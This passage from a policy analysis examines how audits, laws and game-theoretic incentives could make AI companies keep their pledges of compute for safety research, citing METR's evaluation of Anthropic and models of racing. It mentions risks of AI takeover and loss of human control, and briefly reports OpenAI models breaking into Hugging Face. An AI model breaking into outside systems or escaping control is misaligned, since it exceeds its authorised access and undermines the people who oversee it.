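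Such a sample would catch large errors more reliably than small ones. If a fraction *m* of the compute in this category really went on capability research, and the category contained many projects, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project would be about

1 − (1 − *m*)³⁰.

If a reader checks 30 projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use, the chance of drawing at least one mislabelled project is 96 per cent if a tenth of the compute is mislabelled, but only 45 per cent if a fiftieth is. The reader also has to recognise the mislabelled project from a description that the company wrote.

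Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure. According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to verify both that the visible compute follows the split the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. Logs are little help in finding hidden compute, because a company could keep perfect records of its own data centres while doing capability research on chips it rented elsewhere. To check for this, the auditor could compare the logged total with the company's purchases, leases and cloud bills. Even an honest company could easily get its total wrong, since American agencies miscalculated the base for their small-business grants even though their budgets were public.

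Larsen and Dean worry most about work run on outside chips and capability research mislabeled as safety research. Both can distort the figures without anyone intending to lie. Larsen and Dean want companies to state explicitly that they are doing neither. They published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail.

### Which research counts as safety

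Much safety research also makes models more capable. Larsen and Dean define capability compute as compute spent on work with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Anthropic applied a similar rule to mixed projects when it estimated its own safety share. But Larsen and Dean also let research count as non-capability work if its effect on capabilities is "minimal". They think the exact boundary matters little, so long as nobody can use that category for work that greatly advances capabilities. Two auditors could therefore reasonably disagree about how to classify a safety project with a small commercial benefit.

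Westover and Sheffield (2026) give a more explicit rule for doubtful cases in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They want a definition that experts can agree on how to apply, and under which limiting capability compute would slow AI progress even if companies relabelled their work to get around the limit. They acknowledge that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would satisfy both aims, but under a strict limit this would leave the company no compute for safety research. They therefore exempt narrowly defined safety work and product development. When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than exempt capability research by mistake. They don't much mind how the rule treats activities that use little compute.

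The table shows how the two rules would probably apply to three invented projects.

| Project | Larsen and Dean | Westover and Sheffield |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a flaw in a small model to see whether researchers can find it | Not capability research, because it does little to improve models | Not capability research, as narrow safety work |
| Building an AI agent that does alignment research | Capability research, because the agent could also help to build stronger models | Capability research, for the same reason |
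| Developing a tool that shows why a model lies, and might also help engineers fix training problems | Capability research if the tool helps engineers noticeably, but not if the help is minimal | Capability research if the benefit is in doubt and the project uses a lot of compute |

The second project is close to what OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build, so much of the compute in OpenAI's 2023 pledge might not have counted as safety under either rule. Excluding it makes sense for a limit on capability research, since an agent that can do alignment research could probably speed up other AI research too.

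If either rule were used for a safety minimum, it would have the same drawback as Anthropic's strict way of counting, which gives no credit for work that makes models both safer and more useful. Leaders who cared only about meeting the target would favour the hidden-flaw experiment over the other two projects, even if one of those would do more to prevent harm.

### An error of 6 per cent

Larsen and Dean accept that their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a strict limit would have strong reasons to look for loopholes. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. They do not specify in their summary of the estimate whether this means 6 percentage points of all compute or 6 per cent of the figure being checked.

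If the audit's margin of error is in percentage points, a small safety share would be almost impossible to verify. A company that reported giving safety research 5 per cent of its compute might be giving it anything from nothing to 11 per cent, so the auditor could not tell whether the company had kept its promise or ignored it.

The same error would matter much less for a limit on capability research. If a company reported 20 per cent, the true figure could be as high as 26, still far below the 66 per cent in the example without a limit. With the 15 per cent limit that Larsen and Dean use in their forecasts, the true figure would be at most 21. An auditor could be sure that the company had cut capability research substantially, but not that it had met the limit.

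The other reading looks better for a safety minimum if errors in a small category stay small, because 6 per cent of a 5 per cent share is only 0.3 percentage points. But the categories have to add up to 100 per cent, so mislabelling a small part of a large category can greatly change a small one. In the example before the limit, capability research takes 64 per cent of compute and research that does not advance capabilities takes 4 per cent. If the company labelled 6 per cent of its capability research as safety, 3.8 percentage points would move between the categories, and its reported safety research would almost double without safety researchers getting any more chips.

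A limit on capability research is therefore probably easier to audit than a small minimum for safety, whichever reading is right. But it would not guarantee the safety team any compute. In Larsen and Dean's example, the limit frees 46 percentage points of compute, of which customers get 32 and safeguards and safety research get 7 each. A company could give all 46 to customers and still respect the limit. A larger safety minimum would be easier to check. With an error of 6 points, a company that reported 25 per cent would be giving safety at least 19 per cent.

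### Publishing the research instead of classifying it

Auditors might not need to separate safety from capability research if companies had to publish everything they did with the protected compute. *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier set of proposals from AI Futures Project, which also published Larsen and Dean's work, bases its safety minimum on this idea. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have little reason to do it.

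The group would start with a minimum of perhaps 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capability research. Companies would publish all results and nearly all code. Auditors could agree to keep some material secret, such as code that revealed how a model was built, but would make sure that companies published any advance in capabilities. If the arrangement produced useful safety research, the government could raise the minimum to about 25 per cent.

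Companies could instead donate the compute to outside safety organisations. This would be the easiest arrangement to audit, because the recipients would have their own records of the chip-hours they received and a strong incentive to report a shortfall.

Publication could make the research less useful. A company that has to publish its experiments may keep its best training methods out of them, so its safety researchers would study models unlike the ones it sells. AI Futures Project recognises this risk and also expects some safety research to improve capabilities even when companies follow the rules. When estimating the effects of a 25 per cent minimum, it assumes that the safety work would advance capabilities as much as giving another 5 per cent of compute directly to capability research.

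Auditors would still have to check how many chip-hours each published project used, because a company could publish a good paper that took 10,000 chip-hours and report 100,000.

### What a false report would cost

An audit makes a false report easier to discover, but discovery also needs to have consequences for the company. Larsen and Dean want companies to make their disclosures in documents that carry legal penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety framework required by California's SB 53 law, then moving to financial filings or a dedicated regulation as soon as possible. They expect that executives and directors would check the figures more carefully themselves if they faced real liability.

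SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The law doesn't require them to give safety research any particular share of compute. But a company that wrote such a share into its framework would have to deliver it or change the framework, and would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception would probably cover most disputes about projects that combine safety research with other work.

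Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 million would rent a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 fleet for about a day. A company short of chips could save far more by breaking its promise.

The law may do more by protecting employees. It forbids companies to retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious safety risks who tell the authorities that the company has broken the law, if they have good reason to believe it has. Saunders and his co-signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct. But if a company had put its compute share in its framework, a safety researcher there could now argue that a false report about that share was illegal.

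Federal securities law carries heavier penalties. If a company sells shares to the public using a registration statement that contains a material falsehood, investors who lose money can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For most later statements, they must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring its own cases, and executives can go to prison for wilful fraud.

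However, these rules protect investors, and a falsehood is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a listed company reports that it gave safety research 6 per cent of its compute, when it actually gave 3 per cent and used the rest to improve a popular product. Its share price might not fall when the truth came out, leaving investors little to claim. They would have a stronger case if the false figure had hidden a danger that later led to lawsuits or lost customers.

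A report about the past is easier to challenge than a promise. A company's statement that safety research received 5 per cent of its compute last quarter is either accurate or not, but a company that promises 5 per cent for next year and misses it can argue that it meant to provide it and that circumstances changed. American law gives listed companies further protection for many predictions and plans that come with suitable warnings, though not in a company's first public offering. A company that took its duty to investors seriously might therefore publish past figures and avoid promising future ones.

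Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree, under Measure 8.2 of its safety chapter, that their management will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources include computing power, staff, money and access to information. The measure sets no minimum share and concerns managing the risks of the models the code covers, so a company might satisfy it with good safeguards and testing while giving very little compute to long-term research.

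The code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and companies can use the code to show that they meet some of the Act's requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models that give it incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with annual revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion. A false figure in a blog post would not count as an answer to such a request, so the Commission would first have to ask the company how it divided its compute.

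None of these laws requires a company to promise a fixed share of compute to safety research, and each gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague. If the law required companies to publish audited figures, they could no longer stay vague.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusually close access to its work, including some information about compute. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access it gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, as similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

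METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

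METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped this check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as a lack of time. But in September Anthropic had announced that outside evaluators would monitor measurements like its 6 per cent safety share, and METR's assessment left that figure unverified.

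Access to the records would not have guaranteed that the public saw the results. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report to remove details that might help other developers move faster, and it lists compute as a commercially sensitive subject. Anthropic has already published a safety percentage, which reveals much less than a full record of training runs. But an auditor might need to describe the projects behind that percentage to defend it against a sceptic.

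METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, so readers could tell that they were relying on METR's judgement. An auditor of a compute share would need at least this right and the right to report any check that the company cancelled.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that an outsider with access to private material can catch errors. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. The survey error was small, but someone auditing a compute share would have to find errors of the same kind in a company's job records.

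In a later case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure might be higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

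A company that promised 5 per cent and delivered 4.6 could report the result as "about 5 per cent". An auditor would need to see the underlying figure to object, and could then insist on publishing it.

Bot Mutiny notes that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR also disclosed that a team member had discussed a job at Anthropic during the work and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's contributions. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they could keep this pledge without opening their compute records. If a regulator chose the auditor and set the scope, a company could not cancel the audit of its safety compute share halfway through.

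## Keeping a pledge when rivals do not

An audit can show whether a company has kept its pledge, but it does not reduce the cost of keeping it. A company that is losing customers to a rival with no such pledge may decide it can no longer afford the share of compute it promised to safety research, so whether a pledge lasts depends partly on what other companies do.

### A game between two companies

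Suppose companies A and B have each promised part of their compute to safety research. Each can keep its promise, or cut the safety share and use the chips to compete. The table gives invented profits, with A's first. These account for losses from accidents and lost trust, so both companies earn less if both cut than if both keep their promises.

| | B keeps | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
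| **A cuts** | 13, 4 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps its pledge, A earns 13 by cutting and 10 by keeping its own. If B cuts, A earns 6 by cutting and 4 by keeping its pledge. A therefore earns more by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and earn 6 each, when they would have earned 10 each by keeping their pledges. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the same comparison in July. Two companies can reach this outcome even if the leaders of both believe in safety research.

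A penalty for cutting could change the result. Cutting gains a company 3 if its rival keeps the pledge and 2 if its rival cuts, so an expected penalty above 3 makes keeping the pledge better in both cases. With an expected penalty of 2.5, one company would keep its pledge and the other would cut.

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If auditors catch one breach in ten, the penalty has to exceed 30, more than twice what a company earns by cutting alone. A regulator might hesitate to impose a penalty that large, and the companies would know it. Mistaken accusations also weaken the deterrent, because a company that may be punished anyway has less reason to keep its pledge. If auditors catch 30 per cent of breaches but also wrongly accuse 10 per cent of honest companies, the penalty has to exceed 15, compared with 10 if there were no false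 accusations.

Suppose each point in the table is worth $100 million. A company that cuts its safety share when no rival does then gains $300 million, roughly the cost of 1 per cent of OpenAI's end-2025 compute for a year. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter the cut even if detection were certain. The European Union's maximum fine, $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion, would deter it if the company saw more than a one-in-five chance of paying. But that fine is for misleading the European Commission, and a company could cut its safety share without misleading it.

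### When the companies expect to meet again

Companies make this choice repeatedly, so each can punish the other later. Suppose each keeps its pledge until the other breaks one, and then cuts for good. A company that cuts first earns 13 once and 6 in every later round, instead of 10 each time. If it values a profit in the next round at δ times the same profit now, keeping the pledge is at least as good when

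10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43.

Whether a company meets this condition depends on the chance that there will be a next round, as well as on how much its investors value later profit. Few investors would value next quarter's profit at less than half of this quarter's. But if a company thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that someone will win the race for good in this round, its δ is at most 0.4, and it will cut safety research. If both companies know which round is the last, they will both cut in that round. Neither then has anything to gain from restraint in the round before, so they will cut in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

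Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If a breach takes two rounds to detect, the company that cuts earns 13 twice before its rival responds. The condition becomes δ² ≥ 3/7, so δ must be at least 0.65. If detection takes four rounds, δ must be at least 0.81. Frequent audited disclosures would therefore help hold companies to their pledges as well as inform the public.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a richer version of this game in which two firms can change their speed of development at any time. Safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. Once the stronger firm's models get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

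If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by slowing down on its own. In between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Under restraint, the leader stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety and waits, while the follower races to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when safety advances faster, but harder when firms can hide new capabilities for longer. Their model treats the rate of safety progress as fixed, so it can't show how much compute the firms would give to safety research.

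*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players' choices depended on what their opponent did and on who was ahead. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, artificial race in which an unsafe choice put only the player who made it at risk. A real company's unsafe choices also endanger other companies and the public.

### Who should give up the compute

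How much a company loses by keeping a pledge depends on where it takes the compute from. Gan's model of a single company starts with 50 per cent of compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, so any extra for safety comes from capability research or customers.

The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that at full speed this period lasts 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability that people lose control of AI. Both figures come from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan also tried a probability of 25 per cent. The figures are meant for comparing policies, not for estimating the actual danger.

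If the extra safety compute comes from customers, stronger models still arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, each stronger model arrives later. That gives safety researchers more time to learn, but the company also spends longer running models that may already be dangerous. Customers also wait longer for the better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it finishes.

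A company can reduce danger by taking compute from capability research or from customers. Which option loses customers less service for the same reduction in danger depends on how many of those released chips customers could use. Gan finds that taking compute from capability research loses them less if they could use less than about 63.5 per cent of all compute at the end of the period, and that taking it from customers loses them less if they could use more. This threshold depends on the starting split. If capability research already takes more than 64 per cent, taking compute from it loses customers less service however much they could use.

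By Gan's reading of Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This suggests that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research, although the 73 per cent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent. Whether this is the right choice also depends heavily on how much customers would value extra service.

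Gan also asks how much a regulator loses by fixing constant shares before knowing how well safety research works. In the ten versions of the model without spillover, the probability of catastrophe was at most 0.28 percentage points higher than under the best constant shares chosen with that knowledge. Uncertainty about how productive safety research will be is therefore a weak reason for a company to refuse a fixed share.

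Spillover, where safety work also speeds up capability research, is a better reason for caution. With spillover, customers lose less from a given safety share, and an informed regulator would choose a larger one. Not knowing about spillover could lead to a loss of as much as 5.9 points in Gan's main case.

A safety share that changes over time can reduce risk more than a constant one. For the same limited loss of service to customers, a constant share of about 15 per cent reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent, while a share that starts at more than a third and later falls to 5 per cent reduces it to 51 per cent. Early safety research helps because its findings protect against all later dangers.

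OpenAI's 2023 pledge allowed the company to leave most of the pledged compute until the fourth year, when Jan Leike hoped to have an automated researcher. In Gan's model, shifting compute towards safety later in the period makes sense only if safety research becomes at least three times as productive, which an automated researcher might achieve.

### Slowing down alone or together

In the single-company model, competition only limits how long the company can delay, because a rival could catch up in about a year. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three competing companies in the same scenario. Each chooses how much compute to use for capability research, while safety research stays at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three, and finishing earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

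A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much an early finish improves a company's chance of winning. With three companies, *r* = 0.0025, π = 0.5 and κ = 0.075, the delay has to reduce the hazard by about 0.083. Under a rule that binds all three, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough, because no company gains or loses ground and the calculation includes the danger to all of them.

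| Who slows down | Compute for capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each company | 75% |
| One company alone | 0.06% at that company, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% at each company | 6% |
| All three, by at most 12 months | 7.7% at each company | 47% |

When only one of the three companies shows restraint, the benefit is 27 per cent of what it would be if all three showed the same restraint. Its rivals slow down somewhat, which never happens in the two-company game. But the company that shows restraint nearly stops its capability research and makes its rivals more likely to win the prize.

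The model can't measure how strong real competition is, because Gan set κ to make the companies choose 50 per cent. With a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 points to 21.

Gan also tests a minimum safety share without a limit on capability research. If every company has to give safety 25 per cent of its compute, all three raise capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. The model exaggerates the problem, because its companies earn nothing from customers during the race, while Anthropic has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing bills to pay. But a company that kept a real safety minimum could still take some compute from customers to speed up capability research.

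The AI Futures Project pairs its 25 per cent minimum of compute for safety with a minimum of perhaps 70 per cent for outside customers, which would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research.

Publishing capability research would also remove much of the reason to race. If every company immediately shared its findings, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would probably publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

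*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about competition with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe.

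The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an article about the paper, describes a model in which a firm that can convincingly commit to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. A pledge could therefore help even if only one company made it, as long as its rivals believed it. The broken or ambiguous promises of earlier years make new pledges harder to believe.

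*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release products too early when being first brings large advantages, especially when their technologies are alike. But competition may also lead some firms to wait so they can learn from a rival's mistakes.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, paired "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards", as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would have to strengthen its protections. Early versions committed the company to pausing if it could not do so in time. A company has to do little to keep a promise like this until a model reaches the threshold, and by then rivals may have similar models.

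In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard just before having to meet it.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop development whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards. The company said that governments had been slow to regulate AI and that it could not meet the most demanding requirements alone. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if competitors kept going. Anthropic still planned to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

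In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader is also the first to pause, because it loses less by pausing when its rival still has to catch up. But when companies keep their best models private, it is hard to tell who leads, and several companies could each think they are behind.

None of these revisions broke the policy's own rules. All twelve company policies covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a process for updates. A company needs to be able to correct a mistaken threshold, but the same process lets it drop a promise once keeping it becomes burdensome. A company could reduce this problem by requiring a year's notice before any weakening took effect, since it would then have to decide to give up the protection before knowing exactly what it would gain.

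### Whether a reputation for safety pays

A company would not need its rivals' cooperation if customers rewarded it for being careful. In the two-company game, if any company that kept its pledge gained extra business worth more than 3, that would work as well as penalizing companies that broke theirs.

Suppose instead that the reward goes only to a company that is safer than its rival, and that it is worth 2.5. If B cuts, A now earns 6.5 by keeping its pledge and 6 by cutting, so it keeps its pledge. If A keeps its pledge, B still earns more by cutting, even if A's extra business comes from B's customers and reduces B's profit from 13 to 10.5. A reputation for safety could therefore give one company enough reason to keep its pledge while its rival still cuts.

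Safeguards are also more likely than long-term research to give a company a good reputation, because customers can judge how a model behaves but can't see how much compute the research received.

Anthropic's results don't settle whether keeping a pledge helps a company when its rivals don't keep theirs. Its revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, but Mowshowitz thought it had struggled against OpenAI because customers liked some of its models less. Its reputation may have helped, but customers still compared models.

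### Calls to slow down together

In a July 2026 statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

Sam Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare, Axios reported. By then, OpenAI had paused some training after its models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

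In September Amodei called for companies to slow development of stronger models so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. But Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down alone. Anthropic told investors that its business would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its research.

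In the two-company game, A and B would both sign a contract that bound each to keep its pledge as long as the other did, because both would earn 10 instead of 6. Leaders' public statements that they would slow down if the others did don't bind their companies in this way, since each can still break its pledge after the others have slowed down. But if the danger is in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, where both racing and restraint can last, such statements may help by convincing each company that the others will hold back.

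Larsen and Dean argue that audited compute disclosures would let competitors trust a company that said it was slowing down. They estimate that limiting capability research to 15 per cent of compute from January 2027 would delay the period of very rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They think that a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use the time to agree on something more lasting.

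On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting capability directly. Under their proposal, reported by The Next Web in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on how far AI could exceed human ability, and would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before going further. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text.

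Kaplan replied four days later in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with others. But he argued that perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. Companies might also turn to reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

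A limit on capability could make cutting the safety share less tempting, though it would not reserve any compute for safety research. Suppose it reduced a company's profit from being the only one to cut from 13 to 9, because the company could not use the extra chips to pull ahead. Each company would keep its pledge if it expected the other to, since each earns 10 when both keep their pledges. Both could still cut if neither trusted the other. If companies could get around the limit with reinforcement learning, the profit from being the only one to cut might stay close to 13.

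### Minimum shares for the whole industry

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. It also sets no minimum share of compute for safety research. Others have proposed such minimums, but as shares of different totals.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan notes. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November, proposed a minimum share of compute for safety that would apply once models reached a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

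| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Share of what | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues | One third | Research and development budgets | Without waiting for a capability level |
| ptd | 25 per cent, rising later | Compute | By 205 points on the ECI |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 per cent | Compute, with perhaps 70 per cent for outside customers | After a trial at about 5 per cent, if the research proves useful |

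The first two proposals would set similar minimums. If research takes two thirds of a company's compute, as it seems to at Anthropic, a third of that is 22 per cent of the total. Anthropic's own estimate for safety research in July works out at about 4 per cent of all its compute, so meeting either minimum would require a five- or sixfold increase. The comparison is rough because the budgets that Bengio and colleagues had in mind also include salaries.

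The 25 per cent figure comes from nuclear power, where ptd found that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of a plant's capital cost. The capability level comes from comparing AI attacks with Chernobyl, which caused about $700 billion of damage. The most damaging AI attack so far, the 2026 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, caused $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169. If the danger doubles every 5 points, an AI attack could do as much damage as Chernobyl at a score between 203 and 208.

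ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. Nuclear builders spend on known ways to make a reactor safe, while many of the methods that would make advanced AI safe have yet to be discovered. The main argument for the proposal is political: companies might accept a moderate commitment now, and it could set a precedent for stricter ones.

A weakness of the 205-point trigger is that it comes late. AI Futures Project's model places AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field at about 210 points, only 5 points higher. By the time the trigger is reached, companies may think the race is nearly over, and then the threat of later punishment would no longer deter them. A company could also delay testing its best internal model to avoid officially reaching 205. A minimum that rose in steps from today's level would give auditors practice while companies still expected many more rounds.

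### Antitrust law

An agreement among companies to slow down could break the law. American antitrust law generally bans competitors from agreeing to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers, even if they mean well. Courts judge many other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an antitrust case can discourage cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked for official guidance on what companies could do together. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

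The danger depends on what the companies agree to. Joint safety tests and reports of accidents would be easier to defend than a shared limit on compute. If every company agreed to reserve 25 per cent of its chips for safety, customers might get less service and pay more, so the pledge could look like an agreement to limit output. A limit on capability research could leave more chips for customers at first but would delay better products. Gan's model of competing companies has no prices, so it can't show whether customers would gain overall.

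Companies would also have to avoid exchanging commercially sensitive information. An independent auditor could collect each company's records and publish only whether the company had met the minimum, so rivals would not learn how much compute the company had or what it was training.

American antitrust law is more lenient toward some kinds of cooperation. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting work, as Gan notes. Participants that notify the government can also limit the damages they might owe. A shared safety laboratory might qualify, but an agreement by each company to slow its own research is less likely to.

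A law that set a minimum share would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies would be following the law instead of an agreement with one another. They can usually lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by the University of Chicago, explains that firms may support regulation because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

Fudenberg and Koh write that some critics suspect established AI companies of wanting rules to protect their profits. A percentage minimum would cost a small company less money than a large one, but the logging and audits could still burden the small company more. An American minimum would not bind a Chinese competitor, so American companies could still argue that complying with it would make them lose the race.
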